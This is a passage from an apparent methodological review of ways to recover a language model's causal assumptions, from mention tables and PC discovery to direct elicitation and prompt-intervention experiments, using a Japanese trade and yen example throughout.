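The same project also tested rewriting, with worse results. People compared several versions of 50 event descriptions. The extracted wording scored 0.82 for faithfulness to the original meaning, and the language model's rewrites scored 0.04. The sample included only descriptions on which the versions differed, so most rewrites may be better than these scores suggest. Some of the errors are serious, though. For example, one rewrite changed a title about dogs learning to detect cancer in urine into a statement about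 dogs learning to sniff out explosives.

In another case, the model put the effect inside the cause, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. It rewrote "Tiny Flexible Sensors" as "A tiny flexible sensor enables artificial retinas". A stricter prompt could still help Kameyama and colleagues, but they would have to check whether the model followed it.

### Documents written from a chosen causal model

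In ACCESS, the right answer is a matter of judgement. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a causal model first and having a language model write documents to fit it. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called CausalSynth. It draws values, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure, from a known causal model and gives them to a language model as facts the text must include. A separate program reads the values back from the text. If any are wrong, the language model gets a list of the errors and tries again, up to ten times.

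Cheng and colleagues tested conditional independences on values drawn from the causal model, before the language model had written anything. Tests at the 0.05 level wrongly rejected about 5% of the independences, so they report that the independences survive. But values drawn from a causal model satisfy its independences by construction, so the result doesn't show whether the independences survive in the documents.

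The results on the writing itself are more informative. The test used ALARM, a standard model of patient monitoring with 37 variables, and separated common combinations of values from rare ones. On its first attempt, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a text with all the right values for 82% of the common combinations and 18% of the rare ones. After up to ten attempts, the rates were 99% and 88%. The program that read the values back agreed with human annotators 97.8% of the time. That is much better than the extraction figures above, but the task was easier because the program was given the variables to look for.

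Discarding the failed texts would distort the data. In the trade example, the rarest combinations are tariffs and investment without a weak yen, and a weak yen on its own. Suppose a model writes these two correctly 18% of the time and the others correctly 82% of the time, and a researcher keeps only the correct texts. Among the kept texts that mention a weak yen, investment appears in 80% of those with tariffs and 95% of those without. Tariffs and investment are independent given the yen in the causal model, but dependent given the yen in the kept texts. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask for corrections instead. Some bias remains, because 12% of the rare combinations still fail after ten attempts.

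They attribute the failures to associations that the language model learned in training, which override the facts it is given. This is contamination for their purposes, but in causality elicitation nobody assigns the facts, and the model's tendency to favor familiar combinations is part of what a researcher wants to detect. The gap between 82% and 18% is some evidence that a model's expectations influence which facts it combines. It is weaker evidence about causal assumptions, because "rare" here means improbable according to ALARM, and unusual patients may just be harder to describe.

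Cheng and colleagues also ran PC on the drawn values, which shows how well the algorithm does when every entry in the table is right. On ASIA, a model of lung disease with 8 variables and 8 arrows, PC made one error with 1,000 rows and two with 10,000, counting each missing, extra or reversed arrow as an error. On ALARM, which has 46 arrows, it made 12 errors with 1,000 rows and 9 with 10,000. Nine of the 12 errors were in two clusters of variables. In one cluster, a ventilator's settings almost completely determine the next values, which caused the same difficulty as the invented local-content rules and car plants that always appear together.

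PC did far better on these tables than on the stories in ACCESS. The algorithm has limits, but this suggests that much of its difficulty with the stories comes from what a table of mentions contains.

### An earlier system that reads variables from text

*Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced COAT, a system that runs causal discovery on variables that a language model finds in text. In one test, GPT-4 wrote 200 reviews of apples from a known causal graph with seven variables, including size, taste and the reviewer's score. One language model then proposed variables that might explain the scores, another recorded the value of each variable in each review, and the causal discovery algorithm FCI produced a graph from those values. The F1 for the arrows ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 across ten language models.

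Those scores are good, but the conditions were easy because the graph was small and GPT-4 had a list of points that each review should include. The model writes the trade analyses without such a list.

COAT also relies on the assumption that every conditional independence survives when a language model records the values, which the missed mentions of the yen violate. Liu and colleagues checked whether recording errors were related to the apples' attributes. They found no sign of a relationship for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 the p-value was 0.03. Passing this check isn't enough to establish the assumption, because in the yen example the misses are completely random and the independence still disappears.

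Causality elicitation would improve if it borrowed a step from COAT and had a language model check every document for every event once the list of events is final. For the Japanese study, this would take 3,000 yes-or-no questions. It would probably catch many mentions that open-ended extraction misses, and it would remove the need to assign each description to a cluster after the list exists.

### Reading causes from a single text

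A researcher could keep a document's causal claims alongside the table of mentions if language models could read those claims reliably. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 2,500 stories. A language model generated events, the researchers linked them in a causal chain, and the model wrote a story to match. Some of the researchers, who had not seen the chains, read 100 of the stories and correctly worked out the causal order in 98.

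In the main experiments, GPT-4o had to judge whether one event in a story causes another. It did well when the story presented events in causal order, but much worse when the story began with the final effect. For example, a story might begin with a charity fundraiser that was possible because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. GPT-4o often took the event mentioned first for the cause, and this problem was worse in longer stories.

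When asked whether one event leads to another according to an unusual story, GPT-4o also tended to answer from what usually happens. In one such story, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and the question is whether the job leads to happiness.

The same thing happened with real sentences from the web. Yamin and colleagues joined sentences from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims, into short narratives. When a causal link matched the model's assumptions about what is typical, the model answered direct questions correctly 90.9% of the time. When the link conflicted with those assumptions, accuracy fell to 52.1%, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it only to 57.6%.

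The researchers nearly eliminated the problem by asking the model to write out the whole causal graph of the narrative and then taking the answers from that graph. Accuracy was 97.9% without a conflict and 93.2% with one. In the experiments with invented stories, the gain disappeared if the researchers gave the model both the story and its graph when it answered.

These models are about two years old, and newer ones may be less prone to both errors, but anyone who uses one language model to read another's writing should still check for them. If a document argues that tariffs will strengthen the yen and the extracting model assumes they will weaken it, the model could name the event to match its own assumption instead of the author's. Using the same model for both jobs would reduce the conflict but make the error harder to notice.

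The success with whole graphs also suggests counting the causal statements in the 100 analyses by having a language model extract a graph from each one and then counting the arrows. But the stories state their causal links very plainly, and it would be harder to extract a graph from an economic analysis full of conditions and alternative scenarios.

### Whose causal structure the tests recover

The designs cover different parts of the procedure:

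| Test | Who wrote the text | Source of the right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS (Vo and colleagues) | People | Annotators | Grouping, and finding a graph from a table of mentions |
| *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* | People | Annotators | Finding and rewriting descriptions of events |
| CausalSynth (Cheng and colleagues) | A language model, from assigned facts | A chosen causal model | Writing the facts and reading them back |
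| COAT (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4, from assigned facts | A chosen causal model | Finding variables, recording them and finding a graph |
| Narrative tests (Yamin and colleagues) | A language model from assigned links, or web authors | A chosen graph | Reading causal links from one text |

None of these studies tests whether causal discovery recovers the assumptions of the model that wrote the text. In each case, the right answer comes from annotators or from the causes the researchers chose. When a language model writes the text, it also receives the facts or links to include, so it doesn't choose what to mention, and that choice is the only evidence causality elicitation uses.

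A small extension of CausalSynth could test everything after the writing step. A researcher could draw 1,000 rows from a chain like the one from tariffs to the yen to investment, and tell a model which events to mention in each analysis and which to leave out. The researcher could then run Kameyama and colleagues' extraction, clustering and PC on the analyses. If a line appeared between tariffs and investment, the researcher would know that the procedure had created it, because the chain has no direct link between them.

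Testing the whole procedure would require a model that writes without restrictions on content and whose causal assumptions the researcher already knows, perhaps because it was trained to have them. If the procedure missed a strong assumption in that model, researchers would have little reason to trust the graph it produces for a model whose assumptions are unknown.

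## Asking the model for causal links directly

Direct elicitation means asking a model for causal links instead of inferring them from the events its texts mention. For example, a trade official could ask a model whether tariffs would weaken the yen. Each link given in response has a direction, which the PC algorithm often can't determine. But how researchers ask strongly affects how many links they get, and which ones.

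### Chains, statements and missing steps

Marosi, Váradi and Antal (2025), in *From Language to Causality*, ask a model several times for causal chains on a topic, in a format like "tariffs -> weaker yen -> investment". A short program splits each chain into cause-effect pairs and joins them into one graph. It merges two labels if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds 0.8. A threshold above 0.9 might leave "global warming" and "climate change" separate, while one below 0.7 might merge "greenhouse gases" with "climate change".

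Each link also gets a certainty score, based on how readily the model writes the effect after the cause:

Certainty(A → B) = Σᵢ log p(bᵢ | prompt, A, "→", b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁)

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the tokens of B. The score depends on the wording as well as the causal claim. If the model gives "weaker yen" a probability of 0.2 and "depreciation of the yen against the dollar" a probability of 0.01, the scores are −1.6 and −4.6, although the two phrases express the same claim.

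A worse problem arises when merging labels leaves arrows in both directions. Marosi and colleagues add up the scores for each direction and choose the one with the higher total. But the scores are negative, so each extra link lowers the total. Two links that each score −3 add up to −6, so the method would choose the opposite direction if it had a single link at −5. Adding the probabilities instead would give 0.10 against 0.007, and the method would choose the better-supported direction.

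The paper tests the method on 50 topics in ten fields, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models produced more links, though the increase tended to level off. The paper concludes that the method can build "increasingly complex and accurate" graphs, but the experiments only counted links, so a model that invented links freely would have done well.

*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes a system called DEMOCRITUS that collects causal statements on a much larger scale. A model lists subtopics of a field such as economics, then subtopics of those, down to five levels. For each topic it writes causal questions and short statements of the form "X causes Y", and a program turns the statements into links. One run over nine fields started from 90,016 statements and produced 57,390 links among 54,514 concepts. A run on economics alone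 covered 7,004 topics and took 16 hours on one desktop computer.

One of its questions was what causes a rise in the price of gold. The answers included demand for a safe asset, a weaker dollar and geopolitical instability. These are close to the two pathways in Kameyama and colleagues' gold graph, one financial and one geopolitical, although they asked specifically about American investment in AI. An official who wanted only the broad outline could have got much of it by asking that one question.

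DEMOCRITUS is less successful at joining its statements together, because every distinct phrase becomes a separate variable. The biology graph has 36,720 variables and 21,621 links, but its largest connected piece contains only 153 variables, so most of the graph is a list of separate claims. A later step places related phrases near each other on a map, which helps a reader browse but doesn't show which phrases mean the same thing. Mahadevan describes the output as a set of hypotheses, hasn't checked it against data, and leaves tests of repeated runs and of deliberately false statements to future work.

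In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) take causal claims that people made online, such as that climate change causes drought, and ask a model for the steps between cause and effect. They compare three methods: the model writes the whole graph at once, it lists every plausible chain and a program combines them, or it extends chains one event at a time, guided by a search that favours continuations that reach the final effect.

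The number of links depends heavily on how the model is asked. With the same model and the same 95 claims from Reddit, asking for whole graphs gave 981 links, asking for chains gave 2,900, and the longer version of the search gave 3,734. The size of such a graph is therefore a poor measure of how much a model assumes.

To check the links, two annotators extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Joining these pairs end to end produced a database of 1,560 pairs in which the cause leads to the effect, directly or through other events. A program then looked for each generated link in this database. In the largest test, which combined chains from nine models, it could check only 545 of 76,812 links, and 95% of those were valid. When a single model was asked for chains, all the checked links were valid, but there were only 6 in one dataset and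 23 in the other. With the step-by-step search, between 52% and 92% of a single model's checked links were valid, in samples of 13 to 88 links.

These percentages mainly measure whether links point the right way. A link counts as valid if the database has a path from the cause to the effect, and as invalid if it has a path the other way. Links with neither path are left out of the score, so a model could invent links between unrelated events without lowering its accuracy.

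### Combining repeated answers

A model asked twice for causal links will usually give two different lists, so researchers need a rule for combining them. Marosi and colleagues start from every link that appears in any answer, and Allein and Moens also pool all the links from different chains and models. A stricter rule keeps only the links that appear in most answers, or in all of them. If a researcher asks five times and the answers are independent, the rules work out as follows:

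| Chance that one answer includes the link | Appears in at least one | Appears in at least three | Appears in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% | 94% | 33% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |

Pooling the model's answers includes two-thirds of the links that it states only one time in five. Keeping only the links that appear in every answer removes nearly all of those, but also removes two-thirds of the links that the model states four times in five.

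Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, describe all the variables to a model in a single prompt and ask which arrows the graph must contain and which it can't. They ask five times and keep only the answers common to all five, because they pass these on to a causal discovery program, where a false one could do a lot of damage. Their 54 test graphs have about 5 to 15 variables each and come from CauseNet, the collection of causal claims from the web. Each graph has a randomly generated shape, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it whole.

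This filter kept 476 constraints from gemini-2.5-flash and 129 from gpt-5-mini, which had none left for 11 of the 54 graphs. gpt-5-mini may have kept fewer because it was more cautious and listed fewer links each time, or because it listed as many but varied more between answers. Neither would necessarily mean that it assumes much less about cause and effect. We can't tell these explanations apart from the number of surviving constraints alone, so anyone using the rule to study a model should also report how many links each answer contained.

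Precision, the share of stated constraints that are correct, is also hard to interpret. On six standard networks, when the model saw only the variables' names, precision for forbidden arrows averaged 0.927 in single answers and 0.833 after the agreement filter. The reported spread is what five perfect scores and one zero would give, and the zero probably comes from a network where no forbidden arrow survived, so the drop may not mean that agreement made the answers worse. High precision is also easy to achieve here. In a graph with 10 variables and 10 arrows, 80 of the 90 possible arrows are absent, so forbidding arrows at random would be right 89% of the time.

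Baldo and colleagues use agreement as a score instead of a filter. A model rephrases a question such as "Are tariffs a cause of a weak yen?" in several ways and answers each version with yes or no. The consistency score is the share of yes answers:

C(A → B) = yes answers / questions asked

The reverse question gets its own score. If the model says yes to 9 of 10 questions about tariffs weakening the yen, and to 4 of 10 about a weak yen causing tariffs, the arrow runs from tariffs to the yen. Comparing the two directions helps if a model tends to say yes to everything. If the scores still produce a loop, an algorithm looks for the orderings of the variables that fit them best.

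The method aims for an ordering because models, like people, often fail to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. In tests on 12 graphs, mostly from epidemiology and public health, it made the fewest ordering errors on 7 of them when the competing algorithms had data from linear relationships, and on 8 when the relationships were non-linear. It provably finds a correct order if the model's answers favour the right direction for every cause and effect, but Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that they will.

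An ordering would answer only part of the official's question. Every pair of variables is connected by a line, even if the model answered no to every question about that pair. The ordering might place tariffs before gas imports without showing whether the model thinks one affects the other. The raw scores are more useful for finding that out. Asking ten questions in each direction about every pair of the 30 events in the Japanese study would take 8,700 short answers.

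### What agreement can show

Li and Russo note that "consensus does not guarantee correctness". Asking a model the same question repeatedly averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct errors from training because every answer comes from the same model. The model in the Japanese study treated the universal 10% tariff as something Washington was still considering, and it would probably have made the same mistake nearly every time if asked 100 times. Asking several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

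Li and Russo also tested an existing method that builds a graph from a model's answers alone. It became much less accurate at recovering the claims in CauseNet as the graphs grew, with an average F1 of 0.63 on graphs with 5 variables, 0.44 with 10 and 0.36 with 15. A version of PC with 5,000 rows of data scored about 0.6 at every size. Some of the model's errors could be cases where its assumptions differ from what people write on the web, which an auditor would want to find.

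For the official, consistency matters more than truth. If a model claims that tariffs weaken the yen however the question is worded, the ministry should know about it even if the claim is wrong. Rewording the question is a better check than repeating it, since an answer that depends on the phrasing is unlikely to reflect an assumption. Baldo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, so most of the variation in the answers they collected probably comes from the wording. Even complete agreement between answers can't establish whether the model relies on a link when it makes a forecast.

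### How economists draw people's explanations

Economists have faced similar problems when studying what people assume. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked Americans why inflation had risen in 2021 and 2022, and drew each answer as a causal graph. They surveyed 1,029 households in November 2021 and about 1,000 in each of four later surveys. They also surveyed 111 academic economists separately.

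Andre and colleagues had people answer in their own words rather than choose from a list, because open answers show which explanations come to mind without suggesting any. Yes-or-no questions can likewise suggest explanations to a model. A model whose analyses never mention gas imports might still answer yes when asked whether they lower Japan's energy costs, and that answer wouldn't show that gas imports play any part in its usual analysis.

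The researchers prepared a list of 17 factors, such as government spending, labour shortages and price gouging. Two research assistants, who didn't know the aims of the study, read each answer and recorded which factors it mentioned and which it linked. If one assistant recorded a factor, the other did so 88% of the time, compared with 77% for links. When they disagreed, someone reviewed the answer and made the final decision.

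Even trained people with a fixed list of factors therefore disagreed about nearly a quarter of the links, and the answers they coded were far shorter than an analysis of trade policy. A language model that extracts links from such analyses will face the same ambiguities, so researchers should have two people code a sample to see how much agreement is possible.

Andre and colleagues also checked whether people give consistent answers. In a separate survey, 384 people answered twice, three days apart, and the factors they mentioned each time had an average correlation of 0.63. Asking people twice resembles sampling a second document from the same model, except that people may remember what they wrote.

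Economists' graphs had 4.3 factors on average, including inflation itself, and 3.6 links, compared with 3.5 factors and 2.8 links for households. Households focused on supply problems and often blamed the government or corporate greed. No economist mentioned greed. The researchers summarised each group by combining its graphs into one, in which a thicker line meant that a larger share of answers stated the link.

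People's explanations also matched their forecasts. Those who blamed the energy crisis expected higher inflation over the next year, and those who blamed pent-up demand expected lower inflation. People who were given one of these explanations at random made forecasts that differed in the same way. This is good evidence that people's explanations can affect their forecasts, but it doesn't show the same for a language model.

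Andre and colleagues argue that the causal structure of an explanation "cannot be detected by topic modeling or simple word-counting techniques". Causality elicitation also discards that structure when it reduces each text to a row of mentions. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that most households expect a rise in interest rates to increase inflation, because they think firms will pass on their borrowing costs, while most experts expect it to reduce inflation. A table of mentions could still look the same for both groups.

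### Stated links and patterns of mention

The two approaches fail in different ways, and extracting causal claims from the sampled documents offers a third option:

| | Patterns of mention | Direct questions | Claims extracted from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a link | Often missing or unreliable | Stated | Stated |
| Events that every document mentions | Lost | Included if someone asks | Included |
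| Links the model never states unprompted | May appear | May appear if someone asks | Missed |
| Direct and indirect causes | Separable if the tests are right | Often confused | Often confused |
| Typical source of false links | Shared frames, grouping errors and chance | Leading questions | Misread sentences |

The best argument for studying mentions is that a model may rely on causal links that never appear in its writing. Suppose it tends to forecast concessions on rice imports in documents that mention an election in Japan, but never explicitly connects the two. Extracting claims wouldn't reveal the pattern, and an official wouldn't think to ask about it. A table of mentions might reveal it, but a shared frame could also produce the same pattern.

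### Extracting claims from the same documents

A researcher could run both analyses on the same 100 documents. After settling on the list of events, they would have a language model read each document and record every claim that one listed event affects another, and whether it makes the other more or less likely. In a review of open-ended surveys, Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) discuss similar uses of language models to annotate people's answers.

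The fixed list matters because causal claims vary so much in wording. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) used a language model to extract causal claims from a set of texts. Higher inflation came up 58 times, but the link from loose monetary policy to inflation appeared only four times and the link from government spending only three. *Causal Micro-Narratives* (2024) instead has a classifier choose which of 8 listed causes and 11 listed effects of inflation a sentence states. The 30 events in the Japanese study could serve as such a list if labels such as "Tariff impacts may weaken JPY" were split into a cause and an effect.

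A simple measure of how often the documents state a link is

s(A → B) = documents stating that A leads to B / documents mentioning both

Dividing by the number of documents that mention both events keeps the comparison fair. A document can't link two events without mentioning both, so a raw count would be higher for events that often appear together. The stated links would then agree with the mention graph partly by construction.

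In the earlier chain from tariffs to the yen to investment, 40 of 100 documents mention both tariffs and a weak yen. Suppose 30 of them state that tariffs weaken the yen, one states the reverse and nine state no link. The shares for the two directions are then 0.75 and 0.025. PC found a line between the two events but not its direction, which most of the 40 documents give as running from tariffs to the yen.

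The two graphs could also disagree. A link with a high share may be missing from the mention graph because nearly every document mentions the events, or because too few do for PC to detect the link. In either case, its absence is no reason to doubt that the link is one of the model's causal claims.

A line in the mention graph is harder to interpret when no document states the link. The researcher should first read some of the documents that mention both events, to look for duplicate labels or a shared frame. If neither explains the line, the researcher should ask the model whether one event causes the other, wording the question several ways. A consistent yes would suggest a causal link that the model usually leaves unstated, while a consistent no would make it more likely that the model mentions the two events together out of habit.

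Some disagreements are only apparent. A document may omit the yen as an intermediate step and state that tariffs bring investment, even though PC finds no direct link between the two. If PC draws an arrow from investment to the yen but most documents give the reverse direction, the documents are better evidence of the model's causal claims.

Kameyama et al., Marosi et al., Mahadevan, and Allein and Moens report no comparison of this kind. Li and Russo come closer by combining a model's stated links with statistical tests, but their data come from the correct graphs, not from documents the model wrote. Their results are a reason not to merge the two sources automatically, because adding the stated links lowered the final graph's F1 by 0.12 on average when those links were poor and the statistical evidence was good.

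With the Japanese documents, the comparison would need only the extracted claims. The researcher could compare the share of documents stating a link for pairs that PC connected with the share for pairs it did not. If the shares were about the same, PC's lines would contain little information about which links the model claims. If the share were much higher for connected pairs, the official would have a reason to start with those lines.

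## Experiments that change the prompt, the text or the model

Extracted claims and patterns of mention both come from observing what a model writes, so neither can establish whether the model relies on a causal link when it makes a forecast. An experiment can give stronger evidence. Japan's government can't weaken the yen 100 times to see what happens to investment, but a researcher can ask a model for 100 analyses in which the yen has weakened and 100 in which it hasn't. The only significant expense is generating the text.

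Because the researcher chooses the prompt, no hidden factor can influence both the prompt and the text. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) makes a related point formally. For a language model, the probability of a text given a prompt takes the same form as its probability after someone sets that prompt:

P(text | prompt) = P(text | do(prompt))

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise classes changes to a prompt or to a model's internal representations as interventions. Changing a prompt intervenes on the model's input, but if the prompt states that the yen has weakened, the model may or may not treat that as an intervention on the yen. This uncertainty causes much of the difficulty with these experiments.

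### Rewriting texts one concept at a time

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use altered texts to draw a graph of how a model classifies. The model under study carries out most of the steps itself. In one task, it reads descriptions of patients and diagnoses each as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. It then looks at small batches of descriptions and proposes concepts that separate the diagnoses, such as fever or sensitivity to light. For each text, it also records which diagnoses each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.

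The original texts cover only some combinations of concepts, so the model writes more. For example, it might rewrite a description of a patient whose headache gets worse in the light, leaving out the light. A program accepts the rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two other concepts changed. If the rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds, and each round targets every concept in turn. σ-CG, a discovery algorithm that allows loops, then draws a graph of the concepts and the final classification.

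Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues studied three models on three tasks: 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, 2,096 film reviews to label as positive or negative, and 395 cases from Reddit in which the model picks the better of two answers to a question. Nobody knows the true graph of how these models classify, so there was nothing to compare the results with. They tested instead whether a node's parents, meaning the concepts with arrows into it, predict its value better than other sets of concepts do. These are the accuracies for predicting the model's classification, with the parents first and the average of the other sets second:

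| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.62 |

The parents also did better when the target was another concept, by between 0.01 and 0.11.

This comparison favours the parents, because the other sets never contain all of them and are often smaller. Gemini used four concepts for diagnosis. If three were parents, the 13 other possible sets would contain fewer than two concepts on average, and three symptoms will usually predict a diagnosis better than two, whatever the graph looks like. A stricter measure is how often the parents ranked among the three best sets. For diagnosis, Gemini's parents always did, but Qwen's did only half the time. Neither measure shows whether the arrows between concepts point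 the right way, since an effect can predict its cause as well as the cause predicts the effect.

The graphs were fairly stable. As the chains grew longer, the differences between successive graphs fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen, and to a low level for GPT-OSS. That is more evidence of stability than Kameyama and colleagues offer. However, the researchers extracted the concepts only once to save money, so every graph in this test used the same ones. They acknowledge that grouping the texts into different batches could have produced different concepts.

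The rule for accepting rewrites may also hide some causal links. If removing a fever changes how the model perceives three other symptoms, the program rejects the rewrite, even though those changes are evidence that fever affects them. σ-CG also appears to treat all the texts as ordinary data, without using the record of which concept each rewrite targeted. That record could help determine the direction of arrows.

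For the trade official, the main limitation is that the method explains only classifications. It could show which features of a report lead a model to label it pessimistic, but in an open-ended analysis the model chooses which events to discuss and there is no final label to explain. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues leave that kind of writing to future work.

### Two sets of analyses

An experiment on open-ended analyses could keep the original prompt and add one sentence. For 100 documents, the sentence states that the yen has weakened sharply, and for another 100, that it has not. The researcher then compares the other events in the two sets.

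To compare the two sets of documents, it would be better to record whether each event happens in the scenario a document describes than to count mentions of it. If the prompt has the yen holding steady, the model may mention Japanese investment to explain why such investment won't rise. Both prompts mention the yen, so a difference between the sets is less likely to come from the topic alone.

Suppose the model assumes the earlier chain from tariffs (T) to a weak yen (Y) to investment (F), with the same probabilities, which now describe what happens in the scenarios. Investment then happens in 80% of the documents with a weak yen and 20% of the others. What happens to tariffs depends on how the model treats the added sentence. If it treats the yen's fall as imposed from outside, tariffs happen in 50% of both sets, because changing the yen doesn't change what came before it. If it treats the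 fall as evidence about the rest of the scenario, it will infer that tariffs are a likely cause:

P(T | Y) = P(Y | T) × P(T) / P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8

By the same calculation, tariffs happen in 20% of the documents without a weak yen.

This difference determines whether the experiment can choose between the three graphs that PC could not tell apart. The table gives the share of documents with each event, first when the yen has weakened and then when it hasn't:

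| Assumed graph | T, if imposed | F, if imposed | T, if evidence | F, if evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T → Y → F | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| T ← Y ← F | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| T ← Y → F | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Each graph gives a different result if the model treats the fall as imposed, but all three give the same result if it treats the fall as evidence. A researcher who mistook the second case for the first would conclude that the model assumes a weak yen causes tariffs.

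The experiment measures total effects, including those that run through other events. If the prompt sets tariffs instead of the yen, investment happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the documents with tariffs and 32% of those without, although the chain has no direct arrow from tariffs to investment. To check whether the whole effect runs through the yen, the researcher would add a second sentence to the prompt that fixes the yen and see whether tariffs still affect investment.

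Applying the design to all 30 events in the Japanese study would take 30 × 2 × 100 = 6,000 documents. Some events would need rewording first, because it makes no sense to write in a prompt that a piece of advice has happened. With 100 documents in each set, a test at the 0.05 level would detect a difference of 20 percentage points about 80% of the time. But 30 events give 870 comparisons, and about 43 of them would be significant by chance even if no event affected any other. At the 0.001 level, fewer than one would be expected by chance, and the test would still detect a difference of 30 points about 85% of the time. An official interested only in the model's assumptions about the effects of a weaker yen would need 200 documents.

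*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) has a model answer yes-or-no questions about whether setting one variable changes another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of different graphs. With this method, asking one question about each ordered pair of 30 events would require 870 short answers instead of 6,000 documents. However, this is direct elicitation, so the answers may not match what the model does when it writes an analysis.

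### When a model treats a stated fact as evidence

Gui and Toubia (2023) ran into this problem in marketing research. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, they had GPT-4o mini play a grocery shopper and varied the price of 40 products from zero to twice the usual price. They changed only the current price, but when it was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. Those are reasonable inferences about real shops, but they ruin the experiment, because a high price is a different offer when the competing product is also expensive. The model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell as prices increased, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 Americans fell as prices rose.

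Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that someone set the price to $5 or that it happens to be $5. The two readings have different answers, so no improvement in the model can make one response correct for both. "The yen has weakened" is ambiguous in the same way.

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. They gave simulated people the same age and sex, showed them different statements before a survey question, and asked about traits that a statement can't change, such as race and citizenship. The answers differed between the two conditions, so the researchers were in effect comparing different people.

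Better models may not solve this, because inferring background from a few details is part of what makes a model capable. In a test about film recommendations, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which reviews the validity of such studies, also warns that models rebuild the whole scenario when a researcher varies the treatment. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that human subjects, too, may fill in missing details in ways that depend on the treatment. But in a randomised trial, their race and past purchases stay the same whichever treatment they receive.

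Lin and colleagues use traits that should stay fixed as negative controls, and the trade experiment could do the same with dates. If the prompt states that the yen fell in March 2026, the researcher can record which tariffs each document places before March. The fall can't have caused those, except perhaps through expectations. Their measure of drift is

½ × Σ |P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 2)|

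where z runs over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no event, this is just the difference in shares between the two sets of documents. In the chain, it would be 0 if the model treats the fall as imposed and 0.6 if it treats it as evidence. With 100 documents in each set, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.06 on average, so the researcher shouldn't expect exactly zero.

### Giving the yen an outside cause

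The obvious remedy is to give the model a reason for the yen's fall that is unrelated to tariffs. Some evidence suggests this could work. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), most models showed strong "explaining away", which means that when an effect has several possible causes, learning that one occurred made them judge the others less likely. If the stated reason would have weakened the yen with or without tariffs, the fall is no longer evidence about tariffs, and their share should return to 50% in both sets.

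However, the reason given in the prompt can have its own effects. If the prompt says that Japanese pension funds moved money abroad, that would weaken the yen, but it might also directly lead the model to write about Japanese investment in America. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) treats a sentence in a prompt as an intervention on a model's skills, and warns more generally that if the sentence directly activates a second concept, the measured effect combines the effects of both. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated reasons would help, because an effect of the yen itself should appear with all of them.

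Another option is to describe the experiment to the model. Gui and Toubia told models that the price had been drawn at random, and the models' error in predicting real shoppers' choices fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. Some of that gain may have come from a second change to the prompt, which asked the model to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer. A trade prompt could state that a coin toss decided whether the scenario includes a weak yen, and that the toss is unrelated to trade policy. One advantage is that both sets of documents would get the same explanation.

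A researcher could also fix other details in the prompt, such as the level of tariffs, but this can backfire. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never bought it if it cost more, unlike real shoppers. Lin and colleagues found that adding details closely related to the question often reduced drift, while adding general ones such as income and education sometimes increased it. Specifying tariffs in a trade prompt may similarly produce analyses mostly about tariffs.

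The researcher needs to know how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after a comparison with paraphrases. Using the same comparison, they still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

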